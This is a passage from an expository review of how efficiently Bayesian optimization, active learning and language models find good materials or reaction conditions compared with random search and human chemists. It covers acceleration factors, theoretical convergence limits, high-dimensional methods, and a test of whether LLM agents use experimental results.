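| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| A person | 2 | both 1.3 | 1.3 |

Random search can stop as soon as it reaches the target, but people have to fix the size of a grid in advance. The usual count includes every grid point, so a finer grid makes the program look better. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, warn that a grid much finer than the scale on which results change can make grid search look arbitrarily bad. Four of the five factors above 30 come from comparisons with grids, though six factors from different problems can't prove that this explains the gap.

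One of the two comparisons with a person involved battery electrolytes, and there the review lists random choice as 1.3 times as fast as the human. The electrolyte study also found that a learning program was six times as fast as random choice, so the program would be about eight times as fast as the human if both factors refer to the same target.

Only seven of the 33 factors come from real experiments with both methods. Their median of 18 looks even better, but it includes the factors for Smart Dope and BEAR, which shrink a great deal if one counts the training data and the grid's repeated tests in the same way for both methods. The review also describes one of the seven studies as using existing measurements, so there may be fewer than seven physical comparisons. Another of the seven compares two versions of the same program searching for tough printed structures. The version that started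 with knowledge from computer simulations of the structures needed a tenth as many experiments as the other, a larger saving than the typical program achieves over its reference method.

The other 26 factors come from simulated campaigns. In most of these, the program chooses among experiments that somebody has already run and looks up each result. This requires no new experiments and tests both methods on the same data, but the factor depends on how people collected those data. If an earlier optimizer chose the experiments, many of them already use good recipes, so random choice does well too.

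The factor of 100 comes from Ada, a self-driving laboratory that makes thin palladium films. High conductivity has to be balanced against a low processing temperature, so Ada searches for a set of good trade-offs instead of one best recipe. The researchers ran the comparison on a model fitted to Ada's real measurements. In 100 steps, the program found a set of trade-offs as good as the one random choice found in 10,000. A fitted model usually gives smoother results than a real laboratory, and most surrogate models assume smoothness, so the same program might gain less with real films. The factor is also larger than it would be for a single good recipe, because random choice is very slow at finding a whole set of trade-offs.

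The enhancement factor, which compares the best results after equal numbers of experiments, shows smaller gains. In the published campaigns it rises at first, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable (50 to 100 experiments for five variables), and then falls as random choice catches up. Even at the peak, the program's best result is usually less than twice as good as the best random one, and for BEAR's structures it was about 1.2 times as good. Some studies report factors as high as 23, but those compare the number of good candidates each method found rather than the best results.

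The search space limits the enhancement factor. A single random experiment typically gives the median result, so the factor can't exceed the best result in the space divided by the median. If the median recipe yields 60% and the best yields 90%, the limit is 1.5. A low factor may therefore mean only that most recipes in the space were already decent.

### How far random choice gets

An acceleration factor is easier to interpret when we know how many experiments the reference method needs. For random choice, Adesiji and colleagues give the formula

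1/2 = F(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the share of the search space with results below y, and n is the number of random experiments. The chance that all n results fall below y is F(y)ⁿ. Setting it to one half gives the result that random choice has an even chance of reaching in n tries.

For a result in the top 1% of the space, F(y) is 0.99, and n is log(1/2) / log(0.99), or about 69. For a result in the top 0.1%, n is about 693. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut these numbers to about 12 and 115. A laboratory that can run forty experiments would then reach the first target easily but probably miss the second.

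Random search needs about 69 tries for an even chance of a top-1% result, whether there are ten thousand possible recipes or a trillion, because only the share of good ones matters. A campaign that finds a top-1% alloy after testing 40 of a million candidates has therefore beaten chance by much less than the number of candidates suggests.

The same factor can't apply to every target, though. Random choice reaches the top 10% in about seven tries, so a program with a factor of 6 would have to get there on its first or second experiment, before it had learned anything. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the factor kept rising as the target got harder and was highest when the program found the best point in the space. A median of 6 over many studies with different targets is therefore at best a rough guide to what a new laboratory should expect.

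### One set of catalysts, several answers

Rohr and colleagues show how much the goal of a search matters. They used measurements of catalysts for the reaction that releases oxygen when electricity splits water. Each of their four data sets covered 2,121 mixtures of up to four metals from a set of six, with proportions varied in steps of 10%. Because they already knew every result, they could replay the search with different programs and goals. Each replay began with only two random tests, so the count of experiments doesn't leave out a large training set.

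A catalyst counted as good if it was in the top 1%, or 21 of the 2,121. In the first data set, programs with three different surrogate models needed 35 to 55 tests for an 80% chance of finding at least one good catalyst. Random choice needs about 160, so the acceleration factor was roughly 3 to 5.

With the same programs and data, the gain is much larger if the goal is to find 80% of all the good catalysts. The two better programs did this in about 100 tests, whereas random choice would have to test 80% of the whole set, or about 1,700 mixtures. This gain of about 17 times mostly reflects how badly random choice does at collecting every good catalyst. A company that needs one catalyst should expect a gain closer to the smaller figure.

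Across all the tests, the largest gain over random search was about 20-fold, but some settings slowed the search down. A program that always tested the mixture with the most uncertain predicted result was worse than random search at finding good catalysts. In the worst cases, programs needed more than twenty times as many tests as random search, with acceleration factors well below 0.05.

Less extreme choices also affect the gain. Adesiji and colleagues list three comparisons with random choice for the toughness of printed structures. All three used the same kind of acquisition function but different surrogate models, and their gains ranged from 2-fold to 8-fold.

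The programs also needed some results before they became useful. In the catalyst data, a random forest (a surrogate model that averages many decision trees) took about 10 tests to become reliably better than chance, and a Gaussian process, the most common surrogate model, took 30 to 40. A researcher who could run only ten experiments might have done just as well choosing mixtures at random as using a Gaussian process.

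Rohr and colleagues also measured how well the programs learned to predict the activity of untested mixtures, which they consider closer to the aims of basic research. The program that chose the mixtures with the most uncertain predictions beat random choice only after 300 to more than 1,000 tests, depending on the data set. Programs that gave weight to high predicted activity never beat random choice, because they kept returning to the same promising regions. This weakens the case for treating a fast search for the best point as evidence of fast learning in general.

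### Fifty chemists and one reaction

Scientists rarely choose experiments at random, as Rohr and colleagues point out, so beating random search doesn't show that a program learns as fast as a person. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021), Shields, Stevens and colleagues compared a program with people more directly by turning a real reaction into an online game. The reaction uses a palladium catalyst to join two ring-shaped fragments. Players chose the base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature from fixed lists, which gave 1,728 combinations. The team had already run all of them, so the game could return the real yield for any choice.

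Fifty people played, including engineers and chemists from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and students, researchers and faculty from four universities. They could run up to 100 experiments in batches of five and were supposed to use only their memory and the results of the game, not books or websites. The program played 50 times with the same budget, starting each game with five random experiments.

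According to Adesiji and colleagues, the chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program's average had overtaken theirs. The program's lead became statistically significant only after the fifth batch, or 25 experiments. By the end, every run of the program had reached the best yield. Of the 50 people, 28 came within 1% of it and another four within 5%. The review gives the number of variables as ten, but the players chose only five.

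The three best combinations all used a less conventional ligand, which Shields and colleagues think experts were more likely to overlook. The program typically found one of the three within 50 experiments. Random choice without repeats would need about 360 experiments for an even chance of finding one, so the program was at least seven times as fast, which is close to the median speedup in the review.

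Some of the players' shortfall came from stopping early, in some cases because they thought they had already found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore compared the results under two extreme assumptions. The program was significantly better after 25 experiments if nobody who stopped would have improved any further, but there was no significant difference if everyone who stopped would have reached a 100% yield in their next batch. The truth is somewhere in between. Deciding when to stop is part of running a campaign, so it is reasonable to count stopping too early against the players, but the program never faced that decision because it always used its whole budget.

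The program had some preparation before its first experiment, though far less than a chemist's training. The rules describe it as having no knowledge at that point, which is true of the reaction in the game, but the researchers had tuned its settings on published data from six other palladium reactions. They also gave it descriptions of each molecule from quantum-mechanical calculations, so it could treat chemically similar ligands as similar.

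A referee of an early version of the paper objected on different grounds. In the *Peer Review File* (2021), the referee calls the search spaces small and unchallenging, and argues that measuring every combination beforehand defeats the purpose of a method meant for spaces too large to measure. The referee adds that real reactions have at least eight variables, some with hundreds of possible settings. In the published paper, the program also optimized two other reactions in the laboratory, but the contest covered neither.

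As the objection says, the small search space limits how far the result extends. It weakens the comparison itself less, because the people searched the same space as the algorithm, and measuring every option is the only way to know how close each player came to the best yield. A larger space might help either side, since people find it hard to keep track of many variables at once, but their knowledge would rule out more of the bad options.

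### Smaller contests

With only one variable, the program's advantage nearly disappears, because a person can plot a dozen results and see where the peak must be. Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, simulated a search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Adesiji and colleagues report that human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed ten. That result required a suitable acquisition function and suitable settings, which somebody had to find first. Adesiji and colleagues expect the gap to widen with more variables, which is plausible, but a study of one variable can't show it.

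In *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), Duros, Grizou and colleagues had people and an active learning program learn which mixtures would form crystals of a giant ring-shaped molecule. Models trained on the program's experiments were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 77.1% for models trained on the people's. The program also covered about six times as much of the region where crystals form as the people did.

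This result seems to conflict with the catalyst study, where choosing experiments hardly improved predictions. The likely reason for the difference is that a crystal either forms or doesn't, so the problem resembles the search for a melting point, where the useful tests are near the boundary. The program could go straight to the predicted boundary, while some of the chemists moved in small, cautious steps.

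Two years later the group tested teams of people and the program. In Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019), *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, the program proposed 20 experiments at a time and a person picked ten of them. The teams, the program alone and people alone all started with the same data, which gave a prediction accuracy of 66.5%. After 100 more experiments, accuracy was 75.6% for the teams, 71.8% for the program alone and 66.3% for people alone, so the experiments people chose alone had not improved the predictions.

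These figures come from three teams, two runs of the program and two people. One person explored about as widely as the program, while the other did little better than random choice. The program's accuracy differed between the two studies by more than ten percentage points, although both used the same molecule. That difference is larger than the gap between any two methods in the second study. The program beat unaided people both times, which is some evidence in its favor, but five runs are too few to establish that the teams do better than the program.

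*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes an older contest, in which a robot tested hypotheses instead of improving a recipe. The robot had to work out which yeast genes are responsible for which steps in the chain of reactions that makes certain amino acids. In each experiment it took a strain with one gene disabled, added a substance to its food and checked whether the strain grew. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain that doesn't grow with chorismate but does with prephenate, which the cell makes from chorismate. The disabled gene must be the one that yeast needs for that step.

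The robot looked for experiments that would narrow down the hypotheses at the lowest expected cost. In trials with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, the robot and the best human did not differ significantly in how many rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. Scientific American reported that the robot spent less money.

According to the paper, the robot's strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random. Random choice therefore cost about 33 times as much as always running the cheapest experiment, so most of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding expensive reagents. The threefold saving is a better measure of what the robot gained by working out which experiments would be informative.

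The robot also relied heavily on a detailed logical model of the pathway that people had given it, so it only had to match genes to steps. Its successor, Adam, went beyond known results and by 2009 had confirmed 12 new hypotheses about which genes encode particular enzymes. But that project took more than 6.6 million growth measurements, so it is better evidence for automation than for learning from few experiments.

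### What the chemists' early lead means

In the game with 50 chemists, the program chose its first five experiments at random. The chemists' early lead was therefore over random choices, and it came from what they already knew about similar reactions. Once there were results to learn from, the program made better use of them than the chemists did and improved faster.

This is a problem for the argument that research needs humanlike learning, because the chemists' advantage came from what they had learned before the game. They may have learned it in a humanlike way, over years of training, which the program couldn't have done. But in this one campaign, a statistical model and a formula for choosing experiments learned more from each result than most of the experts did.

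The chemists' early lead also limits what "few" can mean. A laboratory that could run only five or ten experiments would have done better to rely on a chemist. Similarly, a Gaussian process needed 30 to 40 tests to beat chance reliably in the catalyst data, and the review found the largest benefit at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. Trailing for the first dozen trials hardly matters when each takes an afternoon, but a dozen may be the whole research program when each takes several months, and what people already know could then decide the outcome.

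Nobody knows how general this crossover is. It was observed in only one reaction, and would probably come earlier if the chemists' experience were misleading and later if they knew the reaction well. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory news item *New system combines human, artificial intelligence to improve experimentation* says that human experts outperform AI when working with small data sets or identifying causes. That fits the first few rounds of the game, but the program had overtaken the chemists by the fifteenth experiment, and fifteen experiments is still a small data set by most standards.

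The game may also have understated what people can do. Players had to maximize a single number in a fixed search space, which is the task the program was built for. They couldn't follow up an odd result or order a ligand that wasn't on the list, and they finished in one sitting what the rules described as a month's work. With more time and real stakes, some of them might have thought harder about each batch. In Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), Benjamin Shields says he designed the software so that people could add what they know about a reaction, and that there will always be cases where human expertise is valuable.

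Other groups have tried to combine human experts with these methods. The Oak Ridge system shows researchers early results and lets them vote on what the program should look for next. UChicago PME's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* describes a proposal from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory for people and machines to lead the research together.

Shields and colleagues tested letting the chemists choose the first batch and the program choose the rest. The program got a better start than it had with a random first batch, but in later batches it did about as well either way, with significant differences in only the eighth and ninth. The chemists' knowledge helped them pick five good reactions, but the program learned very little of it from the yields.

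## Why tens of experiments suffice in some search spaces and not in others

The game in which a program overtook fifty chemists had only five variables, with a short list of options for each. Many real problems have more variables, narrower regions of good results or noisier measurements. Whether tens of experiments are enough for one of these problems depends mainly on how well the program's assumptions fit it.

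### No gain without an assumption

Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at four temperatures, A, B, C and D in rising order, and it either works or fails at each one. There are 16 possible patterns of results. If all 16 are equally likely, a success at A gives no information about the other temperatures, because B, C and D each work in half of the patterns in which A works. The chemist might as well pick the next test at random.

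Now suppose the chemist runs the same single experiment but assumes that the reaction can switch between working and failing at most once as the temperature rises. Only eight patterns are left, and A works in four of them. B works in three of those four and D in only one, so after a success at A the chemist should try B.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided repeated tests aren't counted. A problem here is one way of assigning results to options, where both the options and the possible results are finite. If Bayesian optimization beats random search on some of these problems, it must therefore do correspondingly worse on the rest.

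Search algorithms can still be useful despite the No Free Lunch theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems people actually give it. But he warns that a non-uniform distribution of real problems isn't enough to show that a particular algorithm will do well, because the distribution could favor a different one.

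*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*, a 2014 paper, proves that the no-free-lunch theorem does not hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Even where the theorem fails, an algorithm still gets its advantage by making good use of a probabilistic model of the problem, and the model may be wrong.

The theorem supports part of the third position, since a program's efficiency has to come from something it had before its first experiment. But the theorem applies equally to a chemist's search. The assumption behind a Gaussian process, that similar experiments give similar results, is also so broad that nobody had to rediscover it for enzymes, alloys and printed structures. How far it can reduce the number of experiments depends heavily on the number of variables.

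### How fast the numbers grow

Theorists often study this with the Matérn family of kernels, which have a setting, ν, for how smoothly results change. A common choice is 2.5. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that with d variables and no noise, the worst-case error of the best possible method after n experiments shrinks in proportion to

n^(−ν/d)

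The error is the gap between the best possible result and the result at the point the method recommends.

The proof relies on functions that are flat except for one narrow peak. (Bull looked for minimums, so his functions have dips, but the argument is the same.) If the search space is divided into equal cells and the peak is in one of them, a laboratory that has tested only half the cells may have seen only flat results, which give no clue to where the peak is. Smoothness limits how far the laboratory's best result can fall short of the peak, because a very narrow peak in a smooth function can't be very high. Its greatest possible height is proportional to its width raised to the power ν.

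With ν at 2.5, and ignoring constants, a peak of height 0.1 must be about 0.4 of the range wide, since 0.4^2.5 is about 0.1. About 2.5 cells of that width fit along each variable, so about 2.5^d fit in a space with d variables. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore takes about 6 experiments with two variables, 10,000 with ten and 100 million with twenty.

Noise makes the problem harder. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, used similar hidden peaks to show that the number of experiments must grow at least as fast as

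(σ²/ε²) × (1/ε)^(d/ν)

where ε is the acceptable error and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They also derived a bound for the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier two-mixture example, which assumes much smoother results. The table works out these formulas for an error of 0.1, again ignoring constants.

| Variables | Matérn kernel, no noise | Matérn kernel, noise of 1 | Squared-exponential kernel, noise of 1 |
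|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 630 | 230 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 million | 6,500 |
| 20 | 100 million | 10 billion | 420,000 |

The third column assumes a high noise level of 1, ten times the acceptable error. If the noise were 0.1, the factor σ²/ε² would be 1 and the third column would match the second. The missing constants can also change with the number of variables, so the table shows roughly how quickly problems get harder but is a poor way to estimate how many experiments a laboratory will need.

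Smoothness helps a great deal when there are few variables. For the squared-exponential kernel without noise, *Enhancing Gaussian Process Surrogates for Optimization and Posterior Approximation via Random Exploration* (2024) gives methods whose expected error after n experiments on d variables falls almost as fast as exp(−C n^(1/d)), where C is a constant. At that rate, reducing an error of 0.1 to 0.01 would take four times as many experiments with two variables and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

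### Why real problems can be easier

These lower limits describe the worst case, in which a peak sits in flat surroundings and nearby results don't help locate it. In many laboratory problems, results improve gradually as recipes get closer to the good ones, and a program can follow that slope.

Bull's results show that the worst case reflects little of this. A set of evenly spread experiments, chosen in advance, achieves the best possible worst-case rate, but Bull says that in practice any good method that responds to its results will beat such a fixed set. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) still treats Bull's rate as the standard to match. It reports that other researchers have since proved that ordinary expected improvement achieves this rate if the kernel's settings stay fixed.

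Guarantees for particular methods can be even further from practice. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proved a limit on the average error of the upper confidence bound method when the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. For two variables and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the paper's formula gives about 25,000 experiments for an average error of 0.1.

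*Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) compares a proved rate with measured errors. In one simulated problem with four variables, the proved rate implied that going from about 3,000 trials to 22,000 would cut the error by at least 11%, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the average error fell by 96%. The error was still large after 3,000 trials, so a method can do much better than its worst case and still need many experiments.

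Programs usually estimate the kernel's settings from their data, and Bull proved that expected improvement with the standard estimates may never find the best point, even for some smooth functions. The estimate of how much results vary can shrink too quickly, which makes the program overconfident about places it hasn't tested. Bull proposed a more cautious estimate and showed that picking a small share of the experiments at random gives nearly the best possible worst-case convergence rate.

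### Steep peaks and noisy measurements

Adesiji and colleagues tested the effect of a peak's shape in simulations with two variables. They made five search spaces, each with a single smooth peak, that differed only in the peak's width and therefore its steepest slope. For each space, they recorded how many experiments the program had run when its lead over random choice was largest, as measured by the enhancement factor. That number rose linearly with the steepest slope.

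As peaks get steeper, the number of experiments the program needs grows much more slowly than the worst-case formulas might suggest. Halving a peak's width doubles its slope and, with two variables, cuts its area to a quarter. Random choice then needs about four times as many experiments to hit the peak, while the program needs only about twice as many. The program's advantage over random choice should therefore be larger in steeper spaces, and the simulations showed this.

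The researchers then added noise. The program's largest lead stayed about the same size, but in the steepest spaces the program needed far more experiments to reach it. A laboratory looking for a narrow peak may therefore gain more from a more precise instrument than from a better algorithm. However, the simulated spaces were all smooth and had one peak, and a real space with several peaks could mislead the program in ways the simulations didn't test.

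### A bigger advantage and a bigger budget

Adesiji and colleagues also report that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". This need not contradict the theory, because an acceleration factor is a ratio and can rise while both of the numbers in it get larger.

For example, suppose good recipes take up about a fifth of the range of each variable. With three variables, about 1% of the space is good, and random choice needs about 69 tries for an even chance of success. With six variables, only about 0.01% is good, and random choice needs about 6,900 tries. If a program needed 20 experiments in the first space and 500 in the second, its acceleration factor would rise from about 3.5 to 14. But a laboratory that could run only 100 experiments would probably succeed only in the first space.

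The published evidence that the advantage over random choice grows with the number of variables is also weak. Among the comparisons with random choice, the median factor is 5 for the 11 with three or four variables and about 6 for the eight with five to ten, a small difference for so few studies. The better reason to expect the advantage to grow is that random choice gets worse so quickly as variables are added.

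### Searches with dozens of variables

Nick Sahinidis, an engineer at Georgia Tech, thinks self-driving laboratories rely far too much on Bayesian optimization. In *Data-driven optimization*, the abstract of a July talk, Sahinidis (2026) accepts that the method is sensible for smooth problems with few variables, but argues that it struggles with the conditions that matter most in real materials campaigns, including tight budgets, dozens of parameters, strict physical constraints and noise.

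Sahinidis reports a test of 42 optimization programs on 502 problems with between one and 300 variables. Bayesian optimization solved only about 9% of the problems within 2,500 trials. A new algorithm called branch-and-model solved 81%. Sahinidis favors methods like this, which divide the search space into regions.

The gap is large enough to worry anyone planning thousands of trials. It is weaker evidence about searches with few trials, because the test ran for 2,500, and a method that is ahead after 50 can easily be behind by then. The abstract also doesn't specify which Bayesian optimization software was tested, and versions differ a lot. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found in *BO-Arena* that some recent papers compared their methods with weak, outdated or incorrect versions. Even if Sahinidis is right, the winner was also an algorithm, so his result counts against one method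 but not against the idea that machines can learn from few experiments.

Part of the trouble with many variables comes from keeping the kernel's length scale fixed while points in the space get farther apart. With a length scale of 0.5 and a squared-exponential kernel, results at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.5 with two variables but only about 0.0003 with 24, so each result gives almost no information about any other. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, calculated that with 24 variables and this length scale, even 5,000 evenly spread experiments would be practically independent.

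Researchers first dealt with this by assuming that the problem has a simpler structure. Some methods assume that only a few variables matter. If three out of twenty do, Bull's formula gives about 16 experiments instead of 100 million, plus those needed to find out which three. Other methods assume that the result is a sum of separate effects, each involving a few variables. A third group searches a small region around the best point so far. These methods may find a good recipe quickly but miss a better one elsewhere.

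Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi made a much simpler change. They kept the ordinary Gaussian process but changed its initial assumption so that the expected length grows in proportion to the square root of the number of variables. In the example, the length would rise from 0.5 to about 1.7, and the typical correlation would return to about 0.5. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization beat specialized methods on a range of realistic problems, some with thousands of variables. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, identified a related fault in the software. If the starting lengths are too short, the calculation that should correct them gets almost no signal about which way to adjust them.

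These findings show that a problem's difficulty depends on how gently results change across the search space as well as on the number of variables, so a space with a hundred variables can be manageable and one with two can be very hard. But using longer length scales means assuming that results change gently, and a program built on that assumption may miss a narrow peak.

In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an almost linear surrogate model. An ordinary linear model does badly because it keeps recommending points at the edge of the space. Mapping the space onto a sphere fixed this, and the model then matched the best methods on problems with 60 to about 6,000 variables.

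The researchers don't think such a simple method finds the best point in such a space, because they consider a true global search all but impossible when the number of experiments is about the same as the number of variables. With so few experiments, a program can't even work out how each variable affects the result near a single point. It can still find something much better than its starting point, which may be all an engineer wants.

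The budgets in these tests are also much larger than a chemist's. Doumont, Christie and colleagues compared the leading methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables and gave most of them 1,000 rounds of testing. They found no compelling evidence that more complicated surrogate models beat a well-implemented Gaussian process. Restricting the search to a local region didn't improve the rescaled version either. On another set of artificial problems, though, the ranking of methods changed from one problem to the next, much as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

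At one trial a day, 1,000 trials would take almost three years. The recent work therefore gives good reason to think Bayesian optimization can be useful with many variables, but it is not evidence that tens of experiments are enough.

### When choosing the data doesn't help

Active learning can also fail to beat random choice, even with a sensible algorithm. In the search for a melting point, each result ruled out half of the remaining temperatures. Suppose instead that exactly one of 1,000 recipes works, and a failed test rules out that recipe but gives no information about which of the others works. The learner then needs about 500 tests on average in any order, so it does no better than testing recipes at random without repeats.

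A bad surrogate model can make an easier problem look like this one. If the assumed lengths are too short, the model gives all recipes far from the existing data the same predicted value and uncertainty, so the acquisition function scores them equally. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi proved that expected improvement then tends to stay close to the best recipe so far, which makes it an unintended local search.

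The goal matters too. The tests of printed structures suggested that a program that always tests the most uncertain point may gain little over an even spread of points planned in advance. When labels are nearly random, a learner that keeps picking the most uncertain cases may use up its experiments on cases that will stay uncertain however often it tests them.

Finally, the advantage disappears when the number of experiments is large compared with the space. Adesiji and colleagues note that the order of the experiments stops mattering once a laboratory will sample enough of the space anyway. A team that could run nearly all of the 1,728 reactions in the chemists' game would gain little from an acquisition function.

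### Campaigns with hundreds or thousands of experiments

Some of the best-known automated campaigns were much larger than forty trials. In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that used the instruments in an ordinary laboratory to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. Guided by Bayesian optimization, the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days over a space of ten variables and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with.

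In 2025, researchers at MIT described CRESt, a system that combines robots with several kinds of AI model. It explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests over three months to find fuel-cell catalysts. The best one contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

The project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which OpenAI announced in 2026, was larger still, with more than 36,000 reactions. It cut the cost of making protein in a mixture of cell components, without living cells, by about 40%. A language model, GPT-5, designed the reactions, so the project wasn't a test of standard Bayesian optimization.

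The size of the search space explains part of these totals. The published campaigns gain most over random choice at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The Liverpool robot had ten variables, so that would be 100 to 200 experiments, but it ran 688, or about 69 per variable. CRESt had a harder space because it could combine many elements in different proportions. Its total also depends on whether we count compositions or tests, since it ran almost four tests for each composition.

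The number of experiments also depends on the goal. All three teams wanted the best result they could get and had no fixed target at which to stop. An open-ended search continues until the budget runs out, and late improvements tend to take more experiments than early ones. CRESt's goal was also demanding because a catalyst had to be both powerful and cheap.

Cheap automation is probably the main reason for the largest total. OpenAI and Ginkgo ran their reactions in six rounds of about 6,000, so the model could use new results to design the next round only five times. Rounds that large would be impractical if each reaction took a chemist a week. The Liverpool robot also worked in batches, but of only 16 experiments each, so its program had 43 rounds.

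So these campaigns are weak evidence that machines need hundreds or thousands of experiments for such problems, because the totals reflect how many experiments the teams could run as well as how many the problems required. A better estimate would come from fitting a model to each finished data set and repeating the search on that model with smaller batches and a fixed target, though, as with Ada's palladium films, a fitted model might make the search look too easy.

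## Whether language models can supply the missing background knowledge

In the online game, the chemists led for the first few batches because they already knew which reactions were likely to work. Language models learn a lot of chemistry and biology from the trillions of tokens they train on, so they might give a program the same head start. They might also make some of the choices that people now make before a campaign begins.

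A language model can do four different jobs in a campaign:

- It can propose each experiment itself, with the earlier results in its prompt.
- It can give a surrogate model a starting guess, or a useful numerical description of each option.
- It can draw up the search space.
- It can run the whole campaign, which includes writing the software, dealing with faults and deciding when to stop.

A language model could propose good experiments from prior knowledge alone, so good proposals don't show that it learns from the results.

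### Proposing reactions directly

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) used six published datasets in which chemists had already run every combination of the options. The datasets contain 648 to 5,684 measurements, although the abstract gives the smallest as 768. As in the chemists' game, a program could pick any combination and look up the real result.

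The team compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization and with random choice. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each data set. Before every experiment, the language model received the full list of options and all the results so far. It had to analyze the trends, form a hypothesis and explain its next choice.

| Reaction and measure | Variables | Combinations | Outcome |
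|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 3 | 960 | Random choice came close to the maximum, so the methods hardly differed |
| Suzuki coupling, yield | 5 | 3,696 | The best language models and Bayesian optimization both did well |
| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, yield | 4 | 4,608 | Anthropic and OpenAI models were clearly ahead |
| Reductive amination, conversion | 5 | 768 | Anthropic and OpenAI models were clearly ahead |
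| Amide coupling, yield | 3 | 648 | Language models did well, and chemical descriptions helped Bayesian optimization |
| Chan–Lam coupling, wanted against unwanted product | 5 | 1,920 | Bayesian optimization was ahead under the strictest scoring |

The language model had a large lead in the Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination data. If we picked one campaign of each kind at random, the language model's result would be better at least 50 percentage points more often than it would be worse. Good combinations were scarce in the Buchwald–Hartwig data, but random choice did fairly well on reductive amination.

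A budget of 20 experiments favors the method that starts with the most knowledge. A Gaussian process may need more than 20 to become useful, as it did in the catalyst data. The comparison therefore shows that the best language models start well, but not that they would still be ahead after 50 or 100 experiments.

The language models were probably also helped by the options in the six data sets, which all included the starting materials as well as the reaction conditions. A program could therefore raise the yield by picking a starting material that reacts easily, which a chemist who needs a particular product can't do. In the game with fifty chemists, everyone had to make the same product.

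Some language models also wasted experiments by repeating combinations they had already tried, despite instructions not to. The models had a different problem with the Chan–Lam data. Each combination had about three measurements, which sometimes disagreed, and MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to a single high measurement. A Gaussian process has a noise term to account for such disagreement.

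MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for well-studied reactions with many separate options and few good combinations. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous variables, such as temperature, and for chemistry with little published literature. They also lean towards Bayesian optimization when a campaign has several goals, though they tested only one such case. This advice matters for the wider dispute because people are supposed to have the advantage over machines on unfamiliar problems.

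### Whether the models had seen the answers

The Buchwald–Hartwig data appeared in 2018 and the reductive amination data in 2023, so both could have been in the language models' training data. A model would benefit even if it had memorized only the few combinations that the original chemists singled out as the best, rather than thousands of yields.

MacKnight and colleagues reply that the models also did well on the amide data, which were probably too recent to have been used in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but the preprint that supplied those data has an identifier from 2024, and the team tested models released in 2025, which could have been trained on it. The team had no access to the companies' training data. A more direct check would be to ask each model for yields from the tables without showing it any results, but the paper doesn't report one.

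The language models struggled most with the data from the Chan–Lam paper, which came out in 2025. This could be because they relied on published answers for the other problems, but the Chan–Lam problem also had two goals and conflicting measurements, so the cause is unclear. When the team put the full paper into the prompt, several models improved and Gemini 2.5 Flash overtook Bayesian optimization. But the paper's title announces the discovery of optimal conditions, so the models may simply have read the answer in the prompt.

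Ruling out memorization would make the results much more useful to chemists, because a general sense of which ligands suit which bonds would help with a new reaction, while memorized yields would not. It still wouldn't show that the models had learned from the 20 experiments.

### Whether the models use the results

One way to find out is to give a language model false results and see whether it does worse. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested BioDiscoveryAgent this way. BioDiscoveryAgent is a system that proposes which genes to disrupt in cells to find the few that affect some trait. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had reported that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system was on average 21% better at finding relevant genes than existing Bayesian optimization methods.

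Gupta and colleagues used five data sets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes. The system chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, or 640 in all. After each round, one version received the true results and another received results shuffled among the genes. The table shows the average number of relevant genes found across the five data sets.

| Language model | True results | Shuffled results |
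|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
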